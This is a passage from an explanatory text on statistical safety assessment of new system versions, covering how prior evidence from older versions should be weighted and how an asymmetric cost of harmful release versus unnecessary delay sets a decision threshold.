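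Littlewood and colleagues show that using the old system's distribution of failure rates as a prior for the new system is optimistic once the new system has passed some tests, even if the assessor is certain that the new system is better. Suppose the old system's failure rate has a 90% chance of being 1 in 100,000 and a 10% chance of being 1 in 100. After 500 clean uses of the new system, this prior gives an expected rate of about 1 in 58,000, since a system that fails once in 100 uses would almost certainly have failed by then. Now suppose the redesign improved the bad case to 1 in 500. The expected rate after 500 clean uses is then higher, about 1 in 11,000, because a bad system is now harder to detect, with a 37% chance of passing all 500 uses.

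Evidence that the old system is safe can also reduce confidence in the new one. *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini, 2022) explains that this happens when the assessor believes only that systems of the new type are usually no worse than systems of the old type. If the old system turns out to be exceptionally safe, the new one may well be worse. In one of the paper's examples, confidence in the new system started to fall after about 500 million failure-free uses of the old one.

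The effect disappears if the new system is probably no worse than the old one, whatever the old one's true rate is, as when engineers add an independent monitor that can only stop dangerous actions. An AI developer could make this argument for a filter added to unchanged weights, as long as the filter couldn't cause the harm in question. The argument would be much harder to defend for a retrained model, because training to fix one fault can introduce another.

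### When one mistake costs more than the other

The last step turns the posterior into a decision. Suppose releasing a version above the 0.5% limit would cost 20 times as much as delaying one below it. If *P* is the chance that the version is above the limit, delay is the cheaper choice when

$$20P > 1-P \quad\Rightarrow\quad P > \frac{1}{21} \approx 4.8\%$$

Old evidence may not apply to the new version, so let *r* be the chance that it does. The overall chance of being above the limit is then *r* times the chance with the old evidence, plus 1 − *r* times the chance without it. In the running example, the new version's own audit puts that chance at 33%, and the reassuring old record lowers it to 3%. Release is justified only if

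$$3\%\,r + 33\%\,(1-r) < 4.8\% \quad\Rightarrow\quad r > 0.94$$

The second row of the table below shows the reverse situation, where the new version has done well in a larger audit but the older versions had rates above the limit. The old evidence is worth 7.5 events in both rows.

| New version's audit | Old versions' average | Chance above the limit, new audit alone | With the old evidence | *r* needed to change the decision |
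|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 in 1,000 | 0.25% | 33% | 3% | 94%, to release |
| 15 in 5,000 | 0.60% | 2.4% | 9% | 35%, to delay |

A developer must be almost certain that reassuring evidence applies before using it to justify a release, but can justify a delay with alarming evidence that probably doesn't apply. This difference depends on how much worse a bad release is than an unnecessary delay. If it were only five times as bad, the threshold would be about 17%, and the reassuring evidence in the first row would need only a 54% chance of applying. If it were 100 times as bad, the threshold would be 1%, and the developer should delay even if that evidence certainly applied.

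A simpler safeguard is to count reassuring old evidence at half weight and alarming old evidence in full. In the first row, this raises the chance of being above the limit from 3% to about 10%, so the developer would delay. But halving the weight biases the estimate. Suppose two old versions have rates of 0.15% and 0.60%, the new one has a rate of 0.30%, and each record carries the same weight. On the log scale, they average 0.30%. Halving the weight of the better old version raises the average to 0.34%, although nothing suggests its data are less reliable. If the analyst starts from that figure for the next version and repeats the adjustment, the bias can build up.

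The asymmetry therefore belongs in the decision rule. The estimate can then describe the evidence as accurately as possible, and the 20-to-1 ratio is applied once, visibly. People who disagree about the ratio can still use the same estimate. Pilditch's stopping tool takes a similar approach. When a model's estimated success rate is below 1%, the tool multiplies the width of the interval by five before deciding whether to stop the test. This gives testers more chances to see a rare success without changing the reported score.

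A developer left to choose the cost ratio has reason to set it low, because a delay mostly hurts the developer, while much of the harm from a harmful release falls on users and outsiders. To limit manipulation, a regulator or outside evaluator should agree to the ratio before anyone sees the new version's results.

It is still right to give reassuring evidence less weight when it is less reliable, for example because the developer chose which old audits to publish. That correction belongs in the estimate, and it would be needed even if both mistakes were equally bad.
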